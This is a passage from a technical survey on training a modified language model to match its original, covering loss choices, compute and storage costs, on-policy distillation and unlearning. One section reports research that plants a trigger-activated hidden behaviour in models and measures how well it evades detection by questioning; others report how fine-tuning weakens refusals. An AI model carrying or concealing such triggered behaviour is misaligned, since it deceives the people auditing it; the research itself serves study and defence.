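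Adding the next-token loss raised the KL divergence in every combination: from 0.10 to 0.14 with the KL loss, from 0.16 to 0.30 with the cosine loss, and from 0.11 to 0.14 with both. Its effect on the benchmarks was less consistent, though it raised the average by 0.8 points when added to the KL loss alone. The cosine loss did almost nothing to limit the divergence caused by the next-token loss, even though it covered every layer. With these two losses together, the divergence rose throughout training and ended at 0.30, compared with 0.31 without the cosine loss. This is probably because the cosine loss doesn't account for which directions matter for the logits.

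Cosine plus KL had the best average, 84.16, and KL alone had the lowest KL divergence from the original, 0.10, but both leads are small. The 0.01 difference in KL divergence could be partly rounding, and nearly all of the 1.1-point lead in the average comes from 0.19 points on MT-Bench. Bercovich and colleagues give one figure per combination, without error bars, and their other results suggest that MT-Bench scores vary by more than this. A model they built under similar constraints, also with a billion tokens of training for the substitutes, scored 8.98 before any end-to-end training, whereas the one in the table scored 8.67. The table is good evidence for leaving out the next-token loss when the aim is fidelity, but weak evidence for adding a cosine loss to KL divergence.

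For the final model, Bercovich and colleagues chose cosine plus KL and trained for 45 billion tokens. Its average score came within 0.4 points of the original's, and the KL divergence fell from 0.11 to 0.08. Nine times as much training removed only about a quarter of the remaining divergence. The scores recovered much faster, reaching 98.8 per cent of the original's average after 3.7 billion tokens.

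### When a hidden-state loss helps

Experiments on pruned models suggest that a hidden-state loss is most useful after severe damage. Muralidharan and colleagues removed 16 of the 32 layers of their 15-billion-parameter model and retrained it on 1.8 billion tokens. They added two losses to the KL divergence, one on a pair of layers and one on the word embeddings. A cosine loss worked best for this. The table shows how the result depended on which layers they paired.

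| Original's layer | Modified model's layer | Next-token loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden-state or embedding loss | – | 2.155 |
| Fourth from last | Fourth from last | 2.141 |
| Third from last | Third from last | 2.141 |
| Second from last | Second from last | 2.150 |
| Last | Last | 2.180 |
| 16th of 32 | Last | 2.240 |

The best pairings lowered perplexity by 1.4 per cent, and the worst raised it by 8.9 per cent. Most of the gain came from matching the hidden states, since pairing the third-from-last layers without the embedding loss already gave 2.145. Matching more than one pair of layers never improved the model and sometimes made it worse. In contrast, the three-layer models of Yu and colleagues did almost as well when the layers were matched in reverse order, but that study measured task accuracy, not next-token prediction.

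Pairing the two models' last layers did harm, even though it is the most obvious choice and later became NVIDIA's default. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute this to the high specialisation of the final one or two layers. Another possible reason is that a model with half its layers missing cannot reproduce the output embedding exactly, and the cosine loss does not account for which of the remaining errors affect predictions, so minimising it conflicts with minimising the KL divergence. The conflict should be smaller for a lightly modified model, which can get much closer to the original's output embedding, where both losses are near zero.

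When Muralidharan and colleagues kept all the layers and made them narrower, the hidden-state loss made no clear difference. After 18.9 billion tokens, the model scored 58.0 per cent on MMLU with this loss and 58.3 without it. Scores on the other two benchmarks differed by 0.2 and 0.6 points, in opposite directions. Training with KL divergence alone for five times as long raised the MMLU score to 62.8. The researchers recommend a hidden-state loss only for models that have lost many layers.

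*Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation* (2026) found a similar threshold in pruned robot-control models. Adding hidden-state matching to ordinary retraining made no significant difference when pruning removed up to 45 per cent of the model. At 63 per cent, it raised the success rate by 2.1 points on one model and 10.3 on another, and at 72 to 81 per cent it raised the second model's by about 20 points. The paper's explanation is that a loss on the output constrains the internal states only indirectly, and constrains them less the more pruning has disturbed them. A light modification disturbs them little, so a hidden-state loss probably adds little to its benchmark scores. The loss may still be worth including if a probe or another program reads the hidden states.

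### Hidden-state matching without the logits

In Puzzle, training on the cosine loss alone improved the model. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result from a similar experiment, which retrained a compressed model with 3.2 billion parameters to match Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, changing only the loss.

| Loss | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
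|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state loss only | about 28 | about 4 |
| KL only | 59.9 | 65.9 |
| KL + squared hidden-state distance | 60.6 | 67.5 |

The model trained only on hidden states scored close to the 25 per cent that guessing gives on MMLU, so it had almost no usable knowledge. Adding the hidden-state loss to KL divergence helped slightly, and a cosine version of that loss gave comparable results.

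The different starting points probably explain most of the contrast with Puzzle. The 51-billion-parameter model already had a KL divergence of only 0.19 and an MMLU score of 78.4, because Bercovich and colleagues had trained every substitute to do the job of the part it replaced. Its hidden states were as wide as the original's, and its layers and unembedding matrix could already turn them into predictions, so the cosine loss only had to reduce small errors.

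The 3.2-billion-parameter model had hidden states with 2,816 entries instead of 4,096. Compression on this scale can do severe damage. The pruned models of Muralidharan and colleagues, for example, began at a KL divergence of 5 to 8. A hidden-state loss cannot repair all of this damage, because it sends no gradient to anything after the layer it compares, so the later layers and the unembedding matrix stay as the compression left them. Because the widths differ, the loss also requires a projection, which can hide a mismatch if it is trainable.

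Ryskulov and colleagues describe the result as a collapse, but they don't give the model's score before training. It may already have been near chance, in which case the hidden-state loss failed to repair the model rather than breaking it. Either way, a cosine loss alone is only reasonable for a model that still works, and even in Puzzle it reduced KL divergence much less than training on KL did.

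### The second forward pass

Matching requires running the original model on every batch. By a common estimate, a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes four. Ordinary training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running a frozen original of the same size adds two, or a third more. The overhead is larger in compression, where the original is bigger than the model being trained. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) measured this overhead at Samsung in *Sparse Logit Sampling*. Ordinary next-token training of a 3-billion-parameter model ran 1.8 times as fast as training it to match an 8-billion-parameter original that ran alongside it. For a 0.3-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter original, ordinary training was 2.9 times as fast.

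Muralidharan and colleagues allowed for the extra computation in matching when they compared it with next-token training on a model pruned to 4 billion parameters, giving the next-token run 150 billion tokens and the matching run 100 billion. Matching reached 37.8 per cent on MMLU, while next-token training reached 24.6 per cent, about what guessing would give. The allowance may have been too small, because by their own figures a matching step with the 15-billion-parameter original should take about 2.2 times as much computation as an ordinary step, not 1.5 times. But next-token training was still at the guessing level after 150 billion tokens, so another 70 billion would probably not have closed the 13-point gap.

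The original also takes up memory, though less than the model in training because it needs no gradients or optimiser data. In tests on single passages of 8,192 tokens, Ryskulov and colleagues found that removing the live 8-billion-parameter original lowered peak memory from about 103 to 78 gigabytes and cut the time per step from 25.9 to 18.5 seconds. A light modification can sometimes avoid the extra copy. If the developer trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, the model can serve as the original with the adapter switched off.

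### Memory for a large vocabulary

The logits can take more memory than the second model. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so one set of logits for 8,192 positions fills 4.2 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. A straightforward KL computation holds several arrays of this size at once: the modified model's logits, their log-probabilities, their gradients and the original's probabilities. Ryskulov and colleagues estimate that memory use peaks at about 250 gigabytes for 32,768 positions, well above the 141 gigabytes on the processor they used.

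To save memory, they compute the loss in chunks. The program multiplies a few thousand output embeddings by the unembedding matrix, adds up the loss for those positions and discards the logits before moving on. It recomputes each chunk's logits for the backward pass. Peak memory at 32,768 positions fell to about 128 gigabytes, which fits on one processor. The loss is mathematically the same, but computing it this way requires an extra multiplication by the unembedding matrix. At 8,192 positions, this made the method slightly slower than an alternative that keeps the modified model's logits in memory.

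On larger jobs, using less memory can also save time. When Ryskulov and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model on passages of 32,768 tokens, the chunked loss let them use one machine instead of four. This greatly reduced the data sent between machines, which cut the time per step from 57 to 12 seconds.

### Storing the original's outputs

A developer who plans several training runs on the same text can run the original model once and store its outputs. Storing every logit is rarely practical. Anshumann and colleagues estimate that Llama 3's logits for a trillion tokens of text would take up 128 petabytes. Most developers therefore keep only the largest logits at each position. Ryskulov and colleagues keep 100, and *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) keeps 600. The table applies the storage formulas from *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban,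 2026) to Qwen3-8B, which has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

| Stored at each position | Bytes per position | Total for a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All logits | 303,872 | 304 TB |
| Largest 1,024 logits | 6,144 | 6.1 TB |
| Largest 256 logits | 1,536 | 1.5 TB |
| Largest 100 logits | 600 | 0.6 TB |
| Output embedding | 8,192 | 8.2 TB |

Keeping only the top tokens changes what the modified model learns. Let $S$ be the set of stored tokens and $M$ their total probability under the original. Ryskulov and colleagues add up the KL terms for the tokens in $S$ only, which gives the gradient

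$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z'_i} = M\,q_i - p_i, \qquad p_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S.$$

The gradient is zero when $q_i = p_i/M$ for the stored tokens and $q_i = 0$ for all others. Suppose the original gives "cup", "pot" and "sink" probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, and the developer stores only the first two. Training then pushes the modified model towards 0.731, 0.269 and 0, which makes it overconfident in the stored tokens. Anshumann and colleagues found this overconfidence in practice.

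Another version rescales both models' probabilities so that they add up to one within $S$. This removes the push towards zero, but then nothing controls the total probability of the missing tokens. A modified model that gave "sink" a probability of 0.5 and kept "cup" and "pot" in the right ratio would have a loss of zero, although its true KL divergence from the original would be 0.54 nats. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that this loss has no gradient in the directions that change only the missing tokens' total probability. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to match an 8-billion-parameter one, using the top 256 tokens. Over 500 steps, the average error in the missing tokens' total probability rose from 0.028 to 0.057, while with the full vocabulary it fell slightly, to 0.026. Adding the next-token loss made the gap between the top-256 and full-vocabulary methods about four times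 smaller, because that loss acts on every token.

Published results on truncation seem to conflict, partly because researchers measure different things. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), storing only the top 128 tokens raised the loss on held-out text by 0.11 nats. *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) reports only limited differences between truncation settings on benchmarks. *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (2025) reports both kinds of measurement for a Llama model with seven layers removed. Storing 50, 100 or 200 logits took 5, 10 or 20 gigabytes. Average perplexity improved from 18.4 to 17.3 to 16.8, while benchmark accuracy stayed at about 65 per cent. Ryskulov and colleagues found nearly the same training loss with 100 stored logits as when running the original model during training, but their profiling runs lasted only 15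 steps, too short to show a slow drift.

Anshumann and colleagues propose storing a random sample of tokens instead of the most probable ones. They draw tokens in proportion to the original's probabilities and use each token's share of the draws as its target. Each target is noisy, but on average the targets equal the original's full distribution, and the gradients equal those the full distribution would give. They tested the method by training a 0.3-billion-parameter model to match a 3-billion-parameter original. The calibration error again compares confidence with accuracy.

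| Stored at each position | Next-token loss | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (next-token training) | 2.81 | 1.2 |
| Top 12 tokens | 2.87 | 4.7 |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.80 | 2.2 |
| Top 300 tokens | 2.76 | 1.5 |
| About 12 random tokens | 2.75 | 0.8 |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7 |

Training on 12 random tokens worked as well as training on the full distribution and better than training on the top 300, because the gradient from the random tokens pointed within 4 degrees of the full one, while the gradient from the top 300 was 30 degrees off. In a larger test, with an 8-billion-parameter original and a 3-billion-parameter student, training on only the original's top 12 tokens mostly preserved which tokens the student chose but distorted how confident it was in them. Someone who measured only acceptance could easily miss this damage. The original accepted 73.0 per cent of the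 tokens this student proposed, almost as many as with the full distribution (73.4), but the student's calibration error was 4.7 per cent instead of 0.2.

The original's output embeddings may be the best thing to store for training a faithful copy, because multiplying them by the original's unembedding matrix gives all the logits. In a 200-step test by Khanbayov and Kurban, the loss from stored embeddings was identical at every step to the loss from running the original during training. Recovering the full distribution from the rescaled probabilities of the top tokens would take 4,097 tokens for Qwen3-8B, because its output embedding has 4,096 unknown entries and each token after the first supplies one equation.

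A stored output embedding can also be used for both parts of the combined objective, since the cosine loss at the last layer compares these same vectors. MaxText lists losses on internal activations as possible only with a live original because it stores only logits. Cosine losses at earlier layers would require storing those layers' activations too, at a similar size per layer. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose output embeddings are twice as wide as Qwen3-8B's, storing the last layer for a 5-billion-token run like those in Puzzle would take about 82 terabytes. Running the original live is simpler for a single run, but storage becomes attractive when many runs share the same text.

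## Which text to match on, and how one behaviour is left free to change

Storing the original's outputs ties a developer to a fixed body of text, so it matters which text that is. If $D$ is the matching text, the loss is an average over passages from $D$:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\right].$$

A passage unlike anything in $D$ adds nothing to this average. If $D$ contains only English encyclopedia articles, the modified model could write code quite differently from the original and still have a loss of zero. Whether its code changes depends on how training generalises, because the same weights process every kind of text.

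Changes and repairs can both spread well beyond the training text. Kevin Lu's *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, October 2025) gives an example of each. Training a chat model on a company's internal documents made it much worse at following instructions in conversation. In another experiment, Lu improved a model's mathematics by reinforcement learning, then trained the unimproved version to match the improved one on a single calculus problem. After 20 updates, each on 256 attempts at that problem, it roughly equalled the improved model on a mathematics contest. Lu reports the contest score and the divergence during training for this run, but no tests in other subjects, so it isn't clear how closely the two models agreed outside mathematics.

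Broad matching text is therefore the safer default. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (Klochkov, 2025) recommends it for removing memorised text from a model. One benchmark asks developers to remove the Harry Potter books and supplies fan wiki articles as the text to preserve. Klochkov instead samples from OpenWebText, a general web collection, because it is larger, developers can reuse it for the next removal, and it should protect general abilities better than text about a single subject.

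### Fixed text and text the modified model writes

When both models read a stored passage, the modified model never has to continue from its own mistakes, but in use it reads everything it has written so far. If it has a 1 per cent chance at each token of making a choice the original would never make, the chance of at least one such choice is 63 per cent after 100 tokens and more than 99 per cent after 500. After such a choice, the model has to continue from text that may be unlike anything in the matching set, and further errors are more likely on such text.

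The remedy is to let the modified model write the text and have the original score it. This is on-policy distillation, because the text comes from the model in training (its "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning). Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, mix the two kinds of text:

1. Choose a fraction $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
2. At each step, with probability $\lambda$, take a batch of prompts and let the modified model write the answers. Otherwise take prompts and answers from a fixed dataset.
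3. Run both models on the result and compute the divergence at every position of the answers.
4. Update the modified model, treating the text as given. The gradient ignores the fact that different weights would have written different text.

They tested this on T5, an older family of language models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and much smaller students of 77 to 800 million. Averaged over the students, the gains in task score over the starting model were 2.1 times those from fixed-text distillation for summarisation, 1.7 times for translation and 1.9 times for arithmetic.

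A short calculation relates the choice of text to the direction of the KL divergence. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the original's and the modified model's distributions over whole answers. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t).$$

Forward KL on answers written by the original model and reverse KL on answers written by the modified model each measure how much the two models differ over complete answers. No divergence computed on human-written text measures this. Nearly identical models write nearly the same text, so matching on its own text should help a lightly modified model less than it helps a small student model.

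Thinking Machines Lab estimates reverse KL in the way that takes the least compute. For each token $y$ that the modified model writes, it computes $\log q(y) - \log p(y)$, which averages to the reverse KL over many samples. This requires only one probability per token from the original model. Because each token gets its own score, answers can also be stopped partway and still be used for training.

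The drawback is that the modified model must keep writing new text, one token at a time, so nobody can store the original's outputs in advance. *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* (Patiño, Rasul and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Hugging Face, writing answers to 64 prompts one after another took 80.4 seconds, while writing them together took 1.9. Batching doesn't make the text out of date, because the weights stay fixed until the next update. The Hugging Face team saves space the same way as with stored outputs, by keeping only the top few log-probabilities at each position.

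Even so, the method can take less computation overall. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that it raised a model's score on a mathematics contest from 60 to 70 per cent with 9 to 30 times less computation than further training on stored answers would have needed. The estimate extrapolates the computation for the stored-answer run. That run also uses next-token training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of training on text the model writes itself.

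*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that on-policy distillation works only when the teacher and student have compatible patterns of thinking and the teacher has abilities the student lacks. A modified copy usually meets the first condition, and the second matters less when the aim is to restore what the copy has lost.

### Restoring instruction following with an earlier checkpoint

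Thinking Machines Lab used the method to undo the damage from the company documents. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B, a chat model, either on the documents alone or on a mixture with 30 per cent chat data. Qwen3-8B had generated the answers in the chat data from a public set of prompts called Tulu 3. The researchers then used Tulu 3 prompts to run on-policy distillation on the model trained on the mixture, with the original Qwen3-8B as the target.

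| Model | Questions about the documents (%) | Instruction following (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the original | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then matched to the original | 41 | 83 |

Matching recovered 4 of the 6 points of instruction following that the model had lost in the mixed training. The model kept its new knowledge although the target didn't have it, presumably because none of the chat prompts were about the documents. Its score on the documents even rose by 5 points. That gain can't have come from the target, which scored 18, so the answers were probably already in the model and matching made it better at producing them.

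The result is encouraging for light modifications, but it is based on one model and two scores, without error bars. The researchers didn't report repairing the model whose score had fallen to 45, so it is unclear how much damage the method can undo. They also didn't compare the method with KL matching on fixed text.

Two simpler remedies did worse. No mixture of documents and chat data fully preserved instruction following, and neither did training only a small adapter. Next-token training made Qwen3-32B worse at following instructions at any practical learning rate, even when the model had written the training text. The researchers suggest that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the updates gradually push the model away from its starting point. A KL loss against a frozen copy avoids the first step of this drift because its gradient is exactly zero while the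 two models are identical, whatever the text.

### The prompt template as part of the matching text

A chat model normally receives a question inside a template, with special tokens that mark where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Removing these tokens changes the model's input, even when the question is the same. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested how much this affects a model's refusal of harmful requests.

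They trained three chat models of 2 to 3 billion parameters on about 15,000 harmless instructions. Half of the loss was KL divergence from a larger model of the same or a closely related family, and half was next-token loss on the dataset's answers. They trained one version of each model with the chat template and another on plain text, then tested both with the template. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with, for two sets of requests.

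| Model | Requests | Before training | Trained without template | Trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

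Training with the template weakened refusal more in every row. Budathoki and colleagues found that it also changed the models' refusal direction more. This direction is the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Its cosine similarity with the direction before training was 0.97 to 0.99 after training without the template, but 0.75 for Llama, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.53 for Gemma after training with it. In Gemma, training with the template also halved the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction.

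They suggest training without the template and deploying with it. But their further tests show that training on plain text shifted much of the damage to prompts without the template. On those prompts, compliance with SORRY-Bench requests rose after plain-text training from 35.2 to 50.6 per cent for Llama, from 19.9 to 41.0 for Gemma and from 44.9 to 57.7 for Qwen. They measured the refusal direction only with the template, so the high cosines don't reflect this change.

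They also tried giving the student and the larger model different templates. Gemma complied with 18.3 per cent of SORRY-Bench requests when only the student had the chat template, 16.9 per cent when only the larger model had it, and 51.4 per cent when both did. They concluded that the student's template is the main cause of the damage, but these figures suggest that it matters more whether both models have the chat template.

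The advice would probably reverse for a model matched to its own original. In this study, the targets and the dataset's answers pulled each student away from its starting point, so it helped to train on a format that users wouldn't see. A loss that pulls the model back towards its starting point should help most on the format users will see. If users can also send text without the template, the matching text should include some of that.

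### Separate text for change and preservation

Suppose a developer wants to change one behaviour. Applying a change loss and a matching loss to the same text produces a compromise. Take a position where the change loss is the next-token loss for a new token $b$, and add forward KL to the original with weight $\lambda$. The sum is smallest at

$$q_v = \frac{\mathbf{1}[v = b] + \lambda\,p_v}{1 + \lambda}.$$

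If the original gives $b$ a probability of 0.01, the modified model ends up at 0.505 for $\lambda = 1$ and at only 0.175 for $\lambda = 5$. The usual solution is to apply the losses to different text. With $C$ for the text on which behaviour should change and $K$ for the text on which it should stay the same,

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim C}\bigl[L_{\text{change}}(x)\bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim K}\bigl[L_{\text{match}}(x)\bigr].$$

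Both terms can then be small at once, provided the model can tell the two kinds of text apart.

### Unlearning with a retention term

In unlearning, developers try to remove knowledge of a subject, and they call the matching loss on other text a retention term. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a method now known as RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. It works on hidden states at one layer $\ell$:

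1. Run the modified model on text about the subject and push its hidden states $h'$ towards a meaningless target.
2. Run both models on ordinary text and penalise the squared distance between their hidden states.
3. Add the two losses with a weight $\alpha$, and update only layers $\ell-2$ to $\ell$.

In the current form, which *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) sets out, the target is a random direction $u$ multiplied by a constant $c$:

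$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h' - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h' - h\|^2.$$

Matching one layer is enough because every later layer stays frozen, so identical hidden states at layer $\ell$ at all positions give identical logits. Squared distance is a better choice than a cosine loss at this layer because the later layers are sensitive to a hidden state's length.

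The first version, described in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used a more specific target. It took the original model's hidden state for "You are a novice at" followed by a dangerous topic, subtracted the state for "You are an expert at" followed by the same topic, and moved the modified model's states in that direction. The retention text was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The first two rows are multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

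| Test | Zephyr-7B, before | Zephyr-7B, after unlearning | Yi-34B, before | Yi-34B, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (%) | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| Cybersecurity (%) | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU (%) | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

Accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell nearly to the level of guessing, while MMLU scores fell by 1.5 and 3.9 points. More answers could have changed than these averages suggest, as Dutta and colleagues showed for compression.

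The researchers had also collected harmless text on biology and computing for the retention term, but unlearning worked better with Wikitext. They explain that training on text too similar to the forgotten subject teaches the model that knowledge again. With less similar text, however, neither loss covers harmless questions on neighbouring topics, where unintended damage seems most likely.

Other methods lower the probability of the unwanted text directly and compute the retention term from probabilities. Klochkov uses the KL divergence between the modified model and the original on the retained text, and he notes that it often does better in experiments than next-token training on that text. *Beyond Forgetting* also lists a squared error between log-probabilities.

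The matching loss can't always limit the effect of the change loss. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, minimises $\log q(y)$ for each unwanted token $y$. Because $\log q(y)$ has no lower limit, Klochkov warns that the gradients can grow until the model collapses. Negative preference optimisation, a later method, shrinks the update towards zero as the unwanted text becomes less likely.

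*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty on weight changes outside a set of directions associated with the forgotten subject. This penalty needs no matching text. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions by 3.22 per cent compared with RMU.

### A behaviour behind a trigger

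Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, needed thousands of models with one hidden behaviour each. They trained every model to work references to a particular topic, such as the NBA, into its answers, but only when the prompt began with a secret code. The trigger was "Your SEP code is" followed by three fixed digits and three random ones. Each update used three kinds of prompt:

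1. With the correct code, the loss was next-token loss on an answer that mentions the topic. Its weight was 1.
2. With a wrong code, the loss was KL divergence from the original. Its weight was 1.
3. With no code, the loss was again KL divergence from the original, with a weight of 5.

The wrong codes presumably stop the model from learning a simpler rule, such as mentioning the topic whenever it sees any code. For the same reason, prompts that narrowly fail the condition are useful matching text in other selective changes. The weight of 5 has no effect at the start, because a fresh copy has a KL divergence of zero from the original. It matters only once the new behaviour starts to appear in ordinary answers.

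Goel and colleagues trained on 270 questions and used the smallest possible adapter on each layer, so they changed very few weights. To check for leakage, they asked a model 20 other questions without the code and had a second AI guess the hidden topic from the answers. A judge scored each guess from 1 (almost unrelated to the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical). The average for Qwen3-4B was 1.38, so its answers revealed very little about the topic.

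An AI agent that could question both the original and the modified model did even worse at finding the topic, and giving it 100 queries instead of 20 hardly helped. Its questions were less like the training questions, and Goel and colleagues suggest that the behaviour is harder to set off by accident on prompts further from the training text. That would mean the preservation generalised well. The preservation was weaker with a subtler trigger. When the code was an invisible character at a random position in the prompt, guesses based on 20 questions without the trigger scored 2.31 on average.

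The selective training also made the behaviour less reliable when it was supposed to appear. A single question with the correct code often failed to reveal the topic, and some endings of the code didn't trigger the behaviour at all. Goel and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training. The heavy weight on preservation may have contributed, but they report no comparison of different weights.

Matching the outputs didn't erase the change from the weights. Goel and colleagues trained an adapter that makes a modified model name its own hidden topic. With the adapter, the average score was 4.76 when the code was absent. A modified model can therefore answer ordinary prompts in nearly the same way as its original and still contain a detectable trace of the new behaviour.

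### Realignment with two frozen targets

The target can also depend on the text. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, consider a developer who fine-tunes a safe model on data from a malicious supplier. The model learns a useful skill, such as writing database queries in SQL, but it also learns to answer harmful requests. The developer wants to keep the skill and restore the refusals:

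1. Freeze the original model from before the fine-tuning. It is the target for harmful prompts.
2. Freeze the compromised model. It is the target for SQL tasks.
3. Start the repaired model as a copy of the compromised one.
4. Match each training example to the target for its type, using forward KL.

On SQL tasks, the repaired model is initially identical to its target, so the SQL part of the loss starts at zero and only penalizes later drift. Despite the paper's title, the published algorithm trains on stored text rather than text the repaired model generates.

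The loss keeps only the target's $K$ most probable tokens at each position, but it avoids the problem that Khanbayov and Kurban found in such losses. It groups all other tokens together and matches their total probability. With $S$ for the kept tokens, $\bar p$ for the target's total probability outside $S$ and $\bar q$ for the repaired model's,

$$L_t = \sum_{v \in S} p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v} + \bar p\,\log\frac{\bar p}{\bar q}.$$

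The table shows Llama-2-7B after an attack that used the model's own chat template, which the repairs also used. SSRD is an earlier method that corrects hidden states.

| Model | SQL answers correct, chat template (%) | Harmful answers, chat template (%) | Harmful answers, minimal template (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 1.7 | 18.6 |
| Compromised | 61.1 | 62.1 | – |
| Repaired with SSRD | 58.2 | 3.1 | 22.3 |
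| Repaired with two targets | 62.6 | 2.4 | 19.7 |

The repair removed almost all of the harmful behaviour and kept the skill, using 1,500 examples and about 15 minutes of training. Guo and colleagues present the last column as a limit of every repair, because a user can bring back harmful answers by changing the template. But the original model gave harmful answers to 18.6 per cent of these prompts, so the repaired model is close to a faithful copy even there, and matching can't be expected to make a model safer than its target.

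The choice of template mattered more during the repair. Matching under the minimal template instead left the model still answering 26.0 per cent of harmful requests in the chat template, even with 6,500 examples. The original model refuses most harmful requests in both formats, but matching it in one format only partly carried over to the other.

Guo and colleagues also removed the SQL target from the minimal-template version of the attack and trained on harmful prompts alone. SQL accuracy was 4.4 points lower than with both targets when they tested with the minimal template, and 8.1 points lower with the chat template. Most of the skill survived without any matching, perhaps because harmful prompts have little in common with database queries. A separate target for the preserved behaviour would probably matter more if the two kinds of prompt were harder to tell apart.

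### When matching blocks the change

All of these designs require the developer to sort text in advance into what should change and what should stay the same. If text is put in the wrong group, the model's behaviour on it is either left unprotected or preserved when the developer wanted it to change. The biology text that weakened unlearning in *The WMDP Benchmark* is one example. Sorting is harder for a developer who wants a model to flatter users less, because flattery can appear in almost any conversation and broad matching text will contain many of the answers that should change.

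Matching can also interfere with what a model learns later. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studies this in unlearned models that developers later fine-tune. Such models can quickly recover what they have forgotten. On a set of questions about fictional authors, the unlearning method RMU lowered a Qwen3-4B model's score from 92.2 to 14.6. Retraining on a tenth of the forgotten questions raised its score on the rest to 89.1.

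One defence is to simulate this attack before release. The developer briefly retrains a copy of the model on the forgotten answers, then trains the model so that the same weight change no longer restores them. A retention term protects the model's other behaviour, but it is difficult to choose a reference to compare the model with after the simulated change. If the reference is the model from before the change, the loss penalises every effect of the change, including ordinary learning.

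Suppose the rehearsed change moves the probabilities for "cup", "pot" and "sink" in the tea example from 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035 to 0.549, 0.406 and 0.045. The loss against the old reference is 0.052 nats, so training will tend to undo the shift. Li and colleagues instead apply the same weight change to the reference, so both models' probabilities shift in the same way and the loss is zero.

Their method, update-matched unlearning, adds a small set of trainable defence weights to an unlearned model:

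1. Retrain a temporary copy of the defended model on the forgotten answers, and record the weight change $\Delta$ after several different numbers of steps.
2. Add $\Delta$ to the defended model and to a frozen copy of the unlearned model.
3. On the forgotten questions, apply the unlearning loss to the defended model with $\Delta$ added.
4. On retained text, match that model to the frozen copy with $\Delta$ added, using KL divergence.
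5. Update only the defence weights, and repeat.
6. Fine-tune several saved versions briefly on a new task, and use the results to choose which version to release.

The gradients of the two retention losses differ by one term. With $p_0$ for the reference's probabilities before the change, $p_\Delta$ for its probabilities afterwards and $q$ for the defended model's probabilities with $\Delta$ added,

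$$\nabla L_{\text{old}} = \nabla L_{\text{matched}} + \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v \bigl(p_\Delta(v) - p_0(v)\bigr)\log q(v)\right].$$

Minimising the extra term lowers the probability of the tokens that the change made more likely. In one training run, Li and colleagues found that the gradient with the old reference consistently pointed against the gradient for learning a new task. A smaller retention weight would shrink the gradient with the old reference without changing its direction.

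They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by varying the weight. They measured new-task accuracy, which is the score on classifying news articles after fine-tuning on that task, and recovery, which is the score on the forgotten questions after retraining on a tenth of them. Without the defence, the unlearned model scored 82.0 on the new task and 45.4 on recovery.

| Retention weight | New task, old reference (%) | New task, updated reference (%) | Recovery, old reference | Recovery, updated reference |
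|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.4 | 82.6 | 44.1 | 42.9 |
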